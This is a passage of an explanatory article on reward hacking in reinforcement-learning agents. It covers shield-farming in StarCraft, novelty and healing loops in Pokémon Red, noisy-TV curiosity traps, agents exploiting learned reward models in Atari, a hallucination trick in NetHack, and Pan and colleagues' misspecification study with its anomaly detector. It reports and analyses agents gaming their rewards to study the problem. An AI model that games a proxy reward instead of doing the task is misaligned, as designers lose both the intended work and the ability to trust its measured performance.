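In *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zawalski, Osiński and colleagues (2021) trained agents with a new learning method, MA-Trace, on 14 of the battles. In one battle, three Protoss Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Protoss Zealots, which have to come close to attack. MA-Trace's median win rate there over ten training runs was 0 percent, because the agents learned that keeping the Zealots alive earned more reward than killing them. The method could learn to fight, since its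 median win rate in the other 13 battles was between 78 and 100 percent.

The size of the rewards makes this easier to understand. *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models* (2022), which uses the same benchmark, gives the bonuses as 10 points for each kill and 200 for destroying the whole enemy team. A Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, so for five Zealots the rewards are:

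- damage: 5 × 150 = 750
- kills: 5 × 10 = 50
- victory: 200

This adds up to 1,000. The benchmark then scales all rewards so that the maximum for a battle is supposed to be 20, which makes each point of damage worth 0.02.

Suppose the Stalkers wear every Zealot down to its last bit of health and then retreat. They have already earned nearly all of the 750 points for damage, and finishing the battle would earn them another 250 for kills and victory. If they let all five shields recharge instead, they can do another 5 × 50 = 250 points of damage. One full recharge is therefore worth as much as winning, and two are worth more. Each recharge adds 5 to the scaled reward, so the agents can exceed the supposed maximum of 20, which assumes that they can do each point of damage only once.

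This calculation ignores discounting and the time that the shields need to recharge, and real agents could hardly time their attacks on each Zealot perfectly. By the same calculation, agents would score even more by farming the shields until the battle is nearly out of time and then killing the Zealots for the bonuses as well. Zawalski and colleagues' agents clearly didn't do this, or they would have won. Their standard networks had no memory of earlier steps, so the agents may not have been able to tell when time was running out.

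Recharging shields alone do not produce the loop. Five of the other battles also included Protoss enemies, and MA-Trace won each of them at least 85 percent of the time. The Stalkers' battle may differ because they can shoot the Zealots and then stay away while the Zealots' shields recover. In the other battles, some enemies can shoot back or there are more Zealots to escape, so waiting is probably more dangerous.

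Other learning methods won the battle that MA-Trace lost. Zawalski and colleagues list win rates of 100 percent for MAPPO and IPPO and 98 percent for QMIX. These figures seem to come from earlier papers, so differences in how the battles were set up could explain part of the gap. Dharna and colleagues say that the exploit has since been patched, but they don't say when, and MA-Trace was still running into it two years after the benchmark came out.

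## What happens when researchers add or train the reward themselves?

The StarCraft agents farmed a reward that the benchmark's designers had written, but it still measured damage in the game. Researchers also use rewards that don't correspond to anything in a game's scoring. They may reward an agent for seeing something new, or train a second neural network to score how well the agent is doing. Agents have farmed these rewards too, and some came closer to standing still than the boat in CoastRunners did, because an agent can sometimes collect such a reward just by keeping the right picture on the screen.

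### Watching the flowers in Pokémon Red

In Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from 1996, the player walks from town to town, catches creatures and uses them in battles. The game shows no running score, so anyone who trains an agent on it has to supply a reward. Major achievements, such as beating a gym leader, are too rare to be the only reward, since the agent may press buttons tens of thousands of times before it reaches one.

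Peter Whidden trained an agent on the game, and a video of an early agent drew millions of viewers in 2023. In an account that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, he describes the first reward he tried, a novelty bonus meant to make the agent explore. At each step, his program did the following:

1. It shrank the current screen to a small picture.
2. It searched a store of earlier pictures for close matches.
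3. If no stored picture was within a set threshold of the new one, it paid the agent a reward and added the new picture to the store.

This worked well at first. The agent quickly left the room where the game begins and went outdoors. Then it got stuck in one part of the starting town, where the screen showed animated water, flowers and people walking about.

The water, flowers and passers-by moved separately, so they kept producing new combinations. If the water has 8 phases, the flowers have 4, and two passers-by can each stand in 20 places, an agent that never moves could see 8 × 4 × 20 × 20 = 12,800 different screens. The road to the next town also offers new screens, but the agent has to walk there to see them, and Whidden found that the animations were a much easier source of reward.

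In the lagoon, the agent earned points from the same three targets again and again. The novelty bonus is given only once for each picture, but the agent kept earning it in the town because the picture there kept changing slightly. The possible combinations could in principle run out, but this might take longer than the training. Whidden describes the agent as watching the flowers and waves, though it may also have moved around a little, since each step would have changed the picture too.

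Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold, so that a picture had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. Suppose the animations change 5 percent of the picture and walking into a new area changes 60 percent. The agent earns a reward for both at a threshold of 3 percent, but only for the new area at 10 percent. After Whidden raised the threshold, the agent began to explore the rest of the map. A higher threshold probably has a drawback, because the agent may no longer earn anything for a new place that looks much like an old one, but he doesn't report this problem.

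Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap needed a reward for novelty, random animation, and an agent that works from raw pixels. If the agent had registered only that there were flowers on the screen, their movement would not have counted as new. They add that the agent might then have found another endless source of novelty in the simplified description.

### A healing reward in the same game

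Whidden later worked with Pleines, Addis and colleagues on *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses a different exploration reward. The agent gets 0.005 the first time it visits each map position in an episode. Moving water doesn't change the agent's position, so standing in the town earns no reward.

This reward could still distort the agent's play. When Pleines and colleagues made it ten times larger, the agent rarely beat the first gym leader. It spent almost all its time exploring, and avoided battles and menus to save steps. This is close to the opposite of staying in one place to collect points.

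Another part of their reward did open a loop. To encourage the agent to look after its team of up to six creatures, they paid it whenever the creatures regained health:

healing reward = 2.5 × Σ (health after − health before) / maximum health

The sum covers the whole team. The agent receives this reward when health goes up but loses nothing when health goes down. If a creature loses half its health and then recovers it, the agent earns 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 points, although the creature is no healthier than before. That equals the reward for visiting 250 new positions and is more than half of the 2 points for an important story event. An agent starts with 10,240 steps. If it could repeat this cycle every 100 steps, it would earn about 128 points from healing, as much as from 64 events.

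Pleines and colleagues found that the agent exploited the healing reward when it started with Bulbasaur, one of the three starting creatures. It reached Mt. Moon, a cave beyond the first gym, in 94 percent of test runs, but never reached Cerulean City on the other side. Other versions of the agent reached the city in 53 to 93 percent of runs. Bulbasaur may be the exception because it learns the move Leech Seed, which drains an enemy's health and gives it to the user, so it can heal during a fight. If the agent also lost reward whenever health fell, the cycle of losing and regaining health would earn nothing, which is roughly the idea behind potential-based shaping.

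The researchers had tried to prevent a different loop, in which the agent raises its creatures' levels by fighting weak wild creatures over and over. They reduced the reward for each level from 0.5 to 0.125 once the team's levels add up to 22. But the agent could still collect rewards repeatedly by healing.

An agent playing Pokémon Red may repeat itself because nothing it tries earns a reward for a long time, not because the repetition earns points. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) reports that agents trained on the game often end up repeating the same actions, opening menus over and over, or wandering about. Its system includes several mechanisms against loops and repeated button presses, and aims only at early tasks such as leaving the player's house and winning the first battle against a rival.

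### The noisy television

Dharna and colleagues call the flower-watching a classic instance of the noisy-TV problem. The name comes from an imagined agent rewarded for surprise that finds a television showing random pictures. The agent can never predict the next picture, so it has no reason to leave. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) calls this the "couch-potato" problem.

Curiosity rewards are usually based on prediction. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict what the agent would see next from its current view and action. The agent's reward was the squared error of that prediction. As the agent spends time in a place, the network learns to predict what the agent sees there, the error falls, and the agent earns more reward by going somewhere else.

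An agent rewarded only for curiosity, and not for score, can play surprisingly well. Burda and colleagues tested such agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and one version collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75 percent of the Atari games. They also hid the end of each episode from the agent, but it still learned to avoid dying, because death sent it back to the start of the game, which it could already predict well.

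This bonus fails when something in the game is random, because the prediction error never goes away. Suppose a light is on or off at random, and the program records this as 1 or 0. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 every time, however long the network trains. The error for a new corridor might start at 1, but it falls towards zero as the network learns. The agent then gets a larger bonus from the light than from the corridor, and it loses that steady bonus if it crosses the corridor to look for something new.

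Burda and colleagues tested this in two versions of a three-dimensional maze, one with a television that the agent could control. They used the television to show that their method is limited because an agent that causes the randomness itself can collect reward "without making any actual progress".

An agent doesn't need to find a television if it can produce the noise itself. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the agent moves through rooms on a grid, and one of its actions fills about half of its next view with random values. It can do this anywhere, so it could farm the bonus without moving. With this action available, an agent rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer states. A second agent, whose reward leaves out the part of the error that comes from unavoidable noise, was almost unaffected. In the example of the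 light, it would estimate that 0.25 of the error is noise and receive a reward of about zero.

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* instead treats a state as less novel if the agent can easily reach it from its current state, as *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) explains. A new picture on the television is only one step away from the last one, so it earns little reward. Whidden's higher threshold had a similar effect, although it was based on differences in pixels rather than the number of steps.

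The flowers are only partly like the television, however. If the water and flowers repeat in a fixed cycle, a network could learn to predict them, and only the people walking about would continue to cause prediction errors. Whidden's bonus rewarded any combination missing from the store, whether or not it was predictable. An agent rewarded for prediction error might therefore have moved on from the flowers sooner.

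### Training a network to supply the reward

When a goal is hard to write as a formula but easy for a person to recognise, researchers can collect people's judgements and train a network, called a reward model, to imitate them. The agent then learns from the reward model's output instead of the game's score.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents with a learned reward on nine Atari games. They hid the score from the agent and used it to check whether a high reward from the model went with good play. The agent first learned to imitate recordings of an expert. An annotator then compared pairs of clips of the agent playing, each 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) long, and said which was better.

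The reward model gives each screen a number. If the numbers in one clip add up to A and those in the other add up to B, the model's estimate of the chance that the annotator prefers the first clip is

P = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

With A = 2 and B = 1, this is about 0.73. Training adjusted the model so that these estimates fit the annotator's choices. The agent then practised for 100,000 steps using the model's reward, the annotator compared new clips, and the cycle repeated. A full experiment had 500 rounds and 6,800 comparisons. In most experiments, the annotator was a program that judged the clips by the real game score, because this let the researchers run many more tests.

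Two details of this set-up favour an agent that stays put. First, the model's reward depends only on what is on the screen, not on the action, so the agent keeps receiving a high reward at every step while a highly rated screen stays up. An Atari score changes only when something happens. Second, Ibarz and colleagues shifted the model's outputs to average zero over the annotated clips, so any screen rated above average gives a positive reward even if the agent does nothing.

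To test the reward models, the researchers took finished models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, these agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept receiving new judgements. The reward from the model rose sharply during training while the real score collapsed.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that went to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. This is about as close as any documented agent comes to standing still and collecting points, although the points came from the reward model, not the game.

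In Private Eye, the player is a detective and could catch a suspect hiding at a window by jumping up to him. The agent instead walked left and right below the window, sometimes jumping and missing. It collected reward from the model but no points from the game. Marklund and colleagues take this as a sign that the model gave reward for almost catching the suspect.

Human annotators also created traps. Ibarz and colleagues found that annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This was meant to help, but it produced what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators marked the agent down for dying, which the game's score does not do, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes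 gained by letting the ball drop and getting an easy hit when play restarted.

The researchers saw lasting exploitation only when they stopped updating the model. While they kept updating it, any exploit that took up much of an agent's time showed up in the clips, and the annotator could mark it down.

### Paying for being about to succeed

Marklund and colleagues offer an explanation for the agent on the ladder, based on the difference between reward and value. The reward of a state is what the agent gets there now, while its value also includes what the agent can expect to get later. The top of the ladder has no reward in the game, but its value is high because a player there can soon get the key.

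People tend to take value (expected future reward) into account when they compare clips. Suppose two clips contain no points, but one ends at the top of the ladder and the other ends on the floor. A sensible person prefers the first. But the formula for training the reward model assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards inside the clips, so the model can fit that choice only by assigning some reward to the ladder itself.

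Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. They prove that the learned reward then equals the value plus a constant, if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state and unlimited data connects all the states. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. They call this mixing conflation.

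It might seem harmless to reward an agent for getting close to success, since this should draw it towards the goal. Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show that it can do the reverse. The agent can choose to stay or to move. The true reward is what the person wants, and the proxy reward is what the agent is trained on. With a final reward of M = 20, the example looks like this:

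| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Result of choosing to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise stays |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 1 | Reaches the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 20 | Returns to the common state |

Like the ladder, the instrumental goal carries a small penalty, but the agent has to pass through it. The proxy's only error is that it gives a reward of +1 there, a twentieth of the final reward, instead of −1.

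Suppose ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. Each round takes 102 steps and earns 1 + 20 = 21 in proxy reward, or about 0.21 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step, nearly five times as much. An agent that maximizes proxy reward therefore stays there, even though the biggest reward is one step away.

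Under the true reward, the agent that keeps moving earns −1 + 20 = 19 per round, or about 0.19 per step. The agent that stays gets −1 per step, the worst possible average here, so a small error in the reward has replaced the best policy with the worst.

Whether the agent stays in place depends on how long it takes to get back to the instrumental goal. Moving earns 21ε/(1 + 2ε) per step in proxy reward, so staying earns more only if ε is less than 1/19. If ε is 1/15, the agent gets back sooner and moving earns about 1.24 per step, so the agent goes on to the terminal goal, as it should, despite the same error in the reward.

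This error amounts to about 10 percent conflation of value with reward. With ε = 0.01, the instrumental goal is worth about 18.6 more than the common state, because the agent is about to lose 1 and gain 20, minus the 0.19 per step it would earn on average in those two steps anyway. A reward made of 90 percent true reward and 10 percent value would therefore be 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6 ≈ 0.96 at the instrumental goal, which is close to the 1 in the table. About 6 percent value would be enough to make the agent stay.

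Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this. For any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy gets the worst possible true reward if the final reward M is large enough and ε is small enough. For a share of 10 percent, the proof requires ε below about 0.033 and M above 900. These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary, since the agent in the example already stays when M = 20.

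The theorem covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the agent can't collect the high reward often and can easily remain in a state with high value but low reward. They leave a general proof to future work. They also say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward models, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

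Montezuma's Revenge seems to have both features, though not quite for the reason Marklund and colleagues give. The key takes a while to come back after the player picks it up, while the agent can stand on the ladder indefinitely. The game also continues after the player completes the level, and Ecoffet and colleagues' agents completed hundreds of levels, although Marklund and colleagues write that it ends after one.

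It is less certain that human foresight put the reward on the ladder. The models that Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating seem to have come from runs in which a program compared clips by their points, not by what might happen next. The models may instead have mistimed the reward. A comparison shows which clip was better but not which moment made it better, so a model may assign some of the reward for the key to the screens just before it. Ibarz and colleagues report that their models matched the real score less well over 25 steps than over 1,000, and that agents could exploit this in games where the timing of a reward matters. In some runs, they also automatically labelled clips of the expert as better than clips of the beginner, which could have taught the model to reward any screen on the expert's route, including the ladder.

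Either way, the agent receives the reward before it succeeds, so the three-state example still applies. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because asking people to ignore the future would not help a model that has the timing wrong. Marklund and colleagues regard the agent below the window as a separate case but don't say why. The model may not have distinguished a near miss from a catch.

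### A language model's reward and a hallucinated goal

A language model can take the annotator's place. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) did this for NetHack, the dungeon game in which many competition entries had camped near the entrance. NetHack often displays a short message about what has just happened, such as "The door opens." The researchers showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, asked it which was better for the player, and trained a reward model on its answers.

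An agent trained on this reward alone got a higher game score than an agent trained directly on the score. But the reward had to shrink with repetition, so Klissarov and colleagues divided the reward for a message by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. The second appearance earns 1/8 of the first reward and the third earns 1/27. Even if a message kept appearing forever, its total reward would be only about 1.2 times the first.

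Without this division, the agent fell into never-ending loops. The language model favoured messages about armour and weapons, which is sensible because a player can use these objects to become stronger. But the agent had no action for using them in that version of the task, so it kept pursuing goals it could not achieve. It was repeatedly collecting reward from the language model, much as the agent on the ladder did with a model of its own.

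The best-known result from this work involves a different reward, for the task of finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. The NetHack Learning Environment, the software the researchers used, gave the agent 50 points for being next to the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues combined these points with the language model's reward, and the agent succeeded in about 30 percent of episodes. Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40 percent. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

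But the agent almost never went below the first level. After surviving there for thousands of turns, it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, and killed and ate it. While the character hallucinates, NetHack displays monsters as other creatures. The agent then approached a monster without attacking it and tried to survive until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The software checked only the appearance, so it counted the task as complete.

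This agent stays in a small part of the game and spends most of its time waiting, but it is not farming by the definition used here. The task ends when the software detects the Oracle, so the trick works only once. The agent exploited the 50 points for the task, not the reward from the language model.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can each lead to acceptable behaviour on their own but to bad behaviour together. They note that an agent trained only on the 50 points did not discover the trick. But that agent made no meaningful progress on the task, and may not have survived long enough to meet a yellow mold. The check for the Oracle was faulty from the start, and the language model's reward probably gave the agent the skills to exploit it, which is less surprising than two sound rewards combining into a bad one.

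The outcome also depended on the wording of the instructions to the language model. With a different prompt that had nearly the same meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. In another test, the researchers kept the original prompt but counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent could still complete the task, but less often.

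## Why does a learner settle on the loop, and do stronger learners escape it?

An agent may stay in a loop because nothing else in the game would earn it more reward, or because it has never found something that would. Its play looks the same in both cases, but better training can help only in the second.

### A coin and a door

The game takes place in a corridor. A coin at one end is worth 1 point and comes back 10 steps after the agent takes it. A door at the other end, 50 steps away, is worth 100 points, and going through it ends the game. The designers want the agent to go through the door. The agent has just taken a coin, and it can either wait for the next one or head for the door.

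Let r be the reward for the coin, k the number of steps between coins, R the reward for the door and T the distance to it. A reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its face value, so staying for ever is worth

rγᵏ + rγ²ᵏ + rγ³ᵏ + … = rγᵏ / (1 − γᵏ)

and leaving now is worth Rγᵀ. The better choice depends on the discount factor:

| Discount factor γ | Farming | Leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
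| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.52 | Farm |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 7.7 | Leave |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 60.5 | Leave |
| 0.999 | 99.5 | 95.1 | Farm |
| 0.99, rewards clipped to 1 | 9.5 | 0.6 | Farm |

The agent should leave at γ = 0.99 but farm at γ = 0.999, even though a higher γ makes it care more about the future. Raising γ increases the value of the door by only a little over half, because the door is just 50 steps away. It makes the coins worth ten times as much, because the agent then gives weight to coins hundreds of steps away.

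A very impatient agent also farms, because at γ = 0.9 the door's reward, 50 steps away, is worth almost nothing, and the agent prefers a coin that comes in 10 steps. The agent leaves only if γ lies between about 0.901 and 0.99895. Researchers use values on both sides of the upper limit. The usual 0.99 is below it, but Mhammedi and Cohan trained their Atari networks with 0.999, which is above it.

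If the researchers clip rewards to 1, the door gives no more reward than a coin, and the agent keeps collecting coins at every discount factor. The first coin alone is worth more than the door because it gives the same reward 40 steps sooner. Clipping may have kept the Kangaroo agent on the first level in this way.

A human player would probably take a few coins and then go. With discounting and no time limit, this is never the best plan. If F is the value of farming and L the value of leaving, then taking n coins before leaving is worth

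F(1 − γⁿᵏ) + Lγⁿᵏ

which is a weighted average of F and L, so it can't be higher than both. The best plan is to leave at once or to stay for ever.

A time limit changes this. Suppose there is no discounting, the game stops after 500 steps, and the agent can see the clock. It can farm for 450 steps, collect 45 coins, and walk to the door just in time, for 45 + 100 = 145 points. Leaving at once earns 100, and staying to the end earns 50. The best player therefore spends nine tenths of the game farming and still reaches the door, as the designers wanted.

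An agent that can't see the clock can't time its exit like this. Unless it leaves at a random moment, it has to choose between leaving at once for 100 points and staying for 50, so it should leave. But if the time limit is longer than 1,000 steps, staying earns more than 100 points, so the agent should stay.

### How early rewards draw an agent in

At γ = 0.99, leaving is worth more than six times as much as farming. A learning agent can still end up farming, because it has to find the door before it can learn its value.

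DQN and Rainbow, the Atari agents described earlier, are based on a method called Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and plays well afterwards. After every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the state it reached, and the maximum is its estimate for the best action there. The bracket is the difference between what the step was worth and what the agent had expected. The learning rate α controls how far the agent moves its estimate each time.

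Suppose all estimates start at 0 and α is 0.1. The first coin raises the estimate for stepping onto the coin to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The next time the agent arrives on the square beside the coin, the estimate for the step that took it there rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. With more visits, the move towards the coin comes to have the highest estimate on each nearby square. The estimates near the door stay at 0 until the agent first goes through it. The agent treats that 0, which only reflects a lack of data, the same as an estimate based on a thousand visits.

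The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes, say one time in ten, picks at random. Early on, this randomness would have been enough to find the door. An agent that moves back and forth entirely at random takes 110 steps on average to get ten squares away from the coin, and about 2,550 to reach the door. But once the estimates on the ten nearest squares favour the coin, the agent moves towards the door on only one step in twenty, and needs about 7 trillion steps on average to get ten squares away. By comparison, Toromanoff and colleagues trained each Atari agent for 200 million frames, which is 50 million actions.

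The agent's behaviour therefore cuts off the experience that could correct it. DQN and Rainbow learn from a memory of past steps, and an agent that stays near the coin fills this memory with steps spent collecting it. Rainbow replays steps more often if it predicted their value badly, which would help it learn about the door, but only after the agent has reached it once. Toromanoff and colleagues noticed a related problem in games such as Breakout, where the player must press a particular button to start. Agents that failed to press it filled their memories with useless steps.

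Other methods, including the one Mhammedi and Cohan used for their networks, adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and they can get stuck in the same way. If any wrong step sends the agent back to the coin, an agent that continues towards the door with probability 0.9 at each step completes all 50 steps in only 0.5 percent of its attempts. With probability 0.99, it succeeds in 61 percent. An agent that starts well below 0.9 and becomes slightly more likely to walk loses coins and almost never reaches the door, so training pushes it back towards the coin. The farming policy is a local optimum, meaning no small change improves it, although a quite different policy would earn more.

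An immediate reward can also mislead an agent when there is no loop. In the Atari game Riverraid, the player flies a plane and can shoot fuel containers or collect them. Toromanoff and colleagues report that shooting one gives points at once, while collecting one only lets the player fly longer. Their agents didn't learn to value the fuel, and died quickly.

### Better exploration removes some loops

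Starting an agent somewhere else and continuing training can show whether it has found the best available loop or is stuck in a local optimum. Suppose the agent starts halfway along the corridor, with the door at one end and a coin at the other. At γ = 0.99, going on to the door is worth 77.8 and going back to the coin is worth 8.1. An agent that learns from this position should start walking to the door, so its earlier farming was a local optimum. At γ = 0.999, the door is worth 97.5 and the coin 98.0, so the agent should go back to farming even after it has learned about the door.

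Mhammedi and Cohan train their networks in a similar way, but to teach them a route rather than to diagnose loops. Their search first finds a high-scoring route through the game. The network then starts near the end of a stretch of that route, where it has little left to do. When it matches the route's reward in at least 20 percent of recent attempts, the starting point moves back. Once it starts from the beginning, it has to match the reward in 95 percent of recent attempts. In the coin game, the agent would reach the door within its first few steps instead of having to find it by luck.

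It is harder to say which of the documented loops were local optima. The lagoon loop in CoastRunners was not one if OpenAI is right that circling earned more than anyone could get by completing the course. In Kangaroo, the human record shows that a much higher score was possible, so the loop wasn't the best way to earn points. But the agent received clipped and discounted rewards, and the loop could have been the best way to earn those. Toromanoff and colleagues list clipping, weak exploration and loops as separate reasons agents play badly, but all three may have contributed in Kangaroo.

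In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, staying at the ladder earns the most proxy reward, so an agent that explored more would still come back to it.

More varied experience seems to help agents in general. Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow-IQN on three Atari games with ten copies playing at once, and compared it with the usual single copy after the same number of learning steps. It scored higher with ten copies in Asterix (about 274,000 versus 28,000), Space Invaders (24,200 versus 7,400) and Ms. Pac-Man (9,900 versus 6,100). They mention that the extra copies may keep an agent from getting stuck in a local optimum. But the ten copies also played about six times as many frames, and they don't report a loop in any of the three games, so this is only indirect evidence about loops.

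A designer can also encourage exploration through the agent's starting estimates. Suppose the agent in the coin game starts by assuming that every untried action is worth 200. It soon learns that the coin is worth less, so it moves on to unfamiliar squares and eventually goes through the door. At γ = 0.99 it will settle on the door. At γ = 0.999 it will explore everything and then settle on the coin, because collecting the coin repeatedly is worth more than the door at that discount factor.

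### Better exploration also finds rarer glitches

Suppose the corridor also has a hidden switch that makes the coin come back at every step. At γ = 0.99, farming with the switch on is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99, well above the 60.5 for the door. A weak explorer gets stuck farming the coin with the switch off. A better one finds the door and does what the designers wanted, but only because it has missed the switch. An even better one finds the switch and farms the coin instead.

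Something like this happened in Montezuma's Revenge, where Mhammedi and Cohan got much further than earlier methods without game-specific knowledge. Their trained networks averaged 196,312 points, compared with 43,791 for Go-Explore and about 14,500 for the best curiosity-based agent they list. Exploration was essential. When they removed the part of the search that favours unfamiliar screens, the search failed to complete even the first level.

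The same search found the glitch with the key in the middle room. Mhammedi and Cohan also had to discard test runs in which a network kept collecting gems in the treasure room. Their agents were stronger but still needed protection from loops, including one that had not concerned earlier researchers.

The amount of play may matter as much as the search method. Mhammedi and Cohan ran their search on the game 100 times for 400 million frames each, or 40 billion frames in total. If an agent had a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering a glitch on any frame, it would find the glitch about 18 percent of the time in 200 million frames, and almost certainly in 40 billion. The real chance depends on what the agent is doing, and an agent that can't get past the first obstacles will never trigger a glitch beyond them.

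Dharna and colleagues describe a similar sequence in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. When the playing area had no boundary, the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the area, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in, and the seekers learned to climb over with ramps. With further training, the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it across the floor, because the physics simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. Although none of this is farming, the bug appeared after several strategies that the researchers had hoped for, and they would have missed it if they had stopped training earlier.

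### Larger networks and sudden changes in behaviour

Exploration is only one part of an agent's capability. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied several others. They trained agents on a proxy reward and measured the results with a separate "true" reward, which represented what the designers wanted. The agents worked in four simulated settings:

- **Traffic:** The agent controls the acceleration of one or more cars on a road with simulated human drivers.
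- **Epidemic:** Each day, the agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions in a population modelled on Austin, Texas.
- **Blood sugar:** The agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes.
- **Riverraid:** The agent plays the Atari game from the screen image.

Pan and colleagues designed nine flawed proxy rewards. Some measured the right things with the wrong weights, others replaced one quantity with another, and one covered only part of the road. They trained networks of different sizes on these proxies. Depending on the setting, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

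| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell with larger networks | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
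| Epidemic | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Blood sugar | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the agent's car has to join a busy highway from a side road, and the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped the car and never merged, earning their reward by standing still like the agent on the ladder. For example, suppose 20 cars are driving at 30 metres per second and would slow to 25 to let the agent in. If the agent merges and also drives at 25, the average speed is 25. If it stays put, the average is (20 × 30 + 0)/21, or about 28.6. The passengers in the stopped car never arrive, but one stopped car barely lowers the average.

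In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, and kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because people may object to restrictions before they see many sick patients. Someone who cared less about political cost could call it good policy, so whether it counts as a failure depends heavily on what the researchers included in the true reward. In the blood sugar task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall.

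Pan and colleagues tested other forms of capability in some of the settings. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement. The true reward rose, then fell, although larger networks had not shown this problem with the same proxy. They also gave the agent finer control of its acceleration in the traffic setting and more test results in the epidemic setting. In both, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell, though only slightly in the epidemic setting.

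The case closest to farming comes from Riverraid. The proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks mostly did well on both, because they flew better, survived longer and scored points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a simulator bug that stops the plane at the beginning of a level. The simulator keeps running, so the agent keeps earning the survival reward without moving. Pan and colleagues don't report whether larger networks found the bug more often, so this case isn't evidence that capability makes farming more likely.

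In most cases, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated over 30 runs of the same agent, even where training on the proxy lowered the true reward, so these proxies were not simply bad measures. But the correlation covers only the kinds of play the agent currently produces, and further training can lead it to play quite differently.

The coin game helps explain the sudden changes. When the discount factor γ rises from 0.9989 to 0.9990, the value of leaving rises from 94.6 to 95.1 and the value of farming rises from 90.4 to 99.5. These changes are small, but the best agent goes from always using the door to never using it. Pan and colleagues changed the size of the network instead, but the cause may be similar. A larger network may be able to carry out a strategy that a smaller one can't, and once that strategy earns slightly more, the agent adopts it completely.

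This makes it risky to predict an agent's behaviour from that of weaker agents. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. They collected 74 trained policies from the traffic and epidemic settings, and one of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward. A detector gets one trusted policy, usually from a small network, but not the true rewards, and has to judge the other policies by their behaviour.

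The detectors compare the probabilities that the trusted policy and the unknown policy give to each action in the same situation. In the coin game, a trusted policy might step towards the door with probability 0.95 and a farming one with probability 0.05, a difference that would be easy to notice. In the actual tests, the best detector score was 88.9 percent, which is how often it ranked a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 percent. But each of the three detectors scored below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks, and one scored 45.2 percent on the epidemic task.

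Even these scores may be too high, because Pan and colleagues left out policies that were hard to label. A detector of this kind could also flag an agent whose play differs because it is better. Pan and colleagues didn't test the detectors on Riverraid, so we don't know whether they would have caught the motionless plane.

### Agents that start with knowledge of the game

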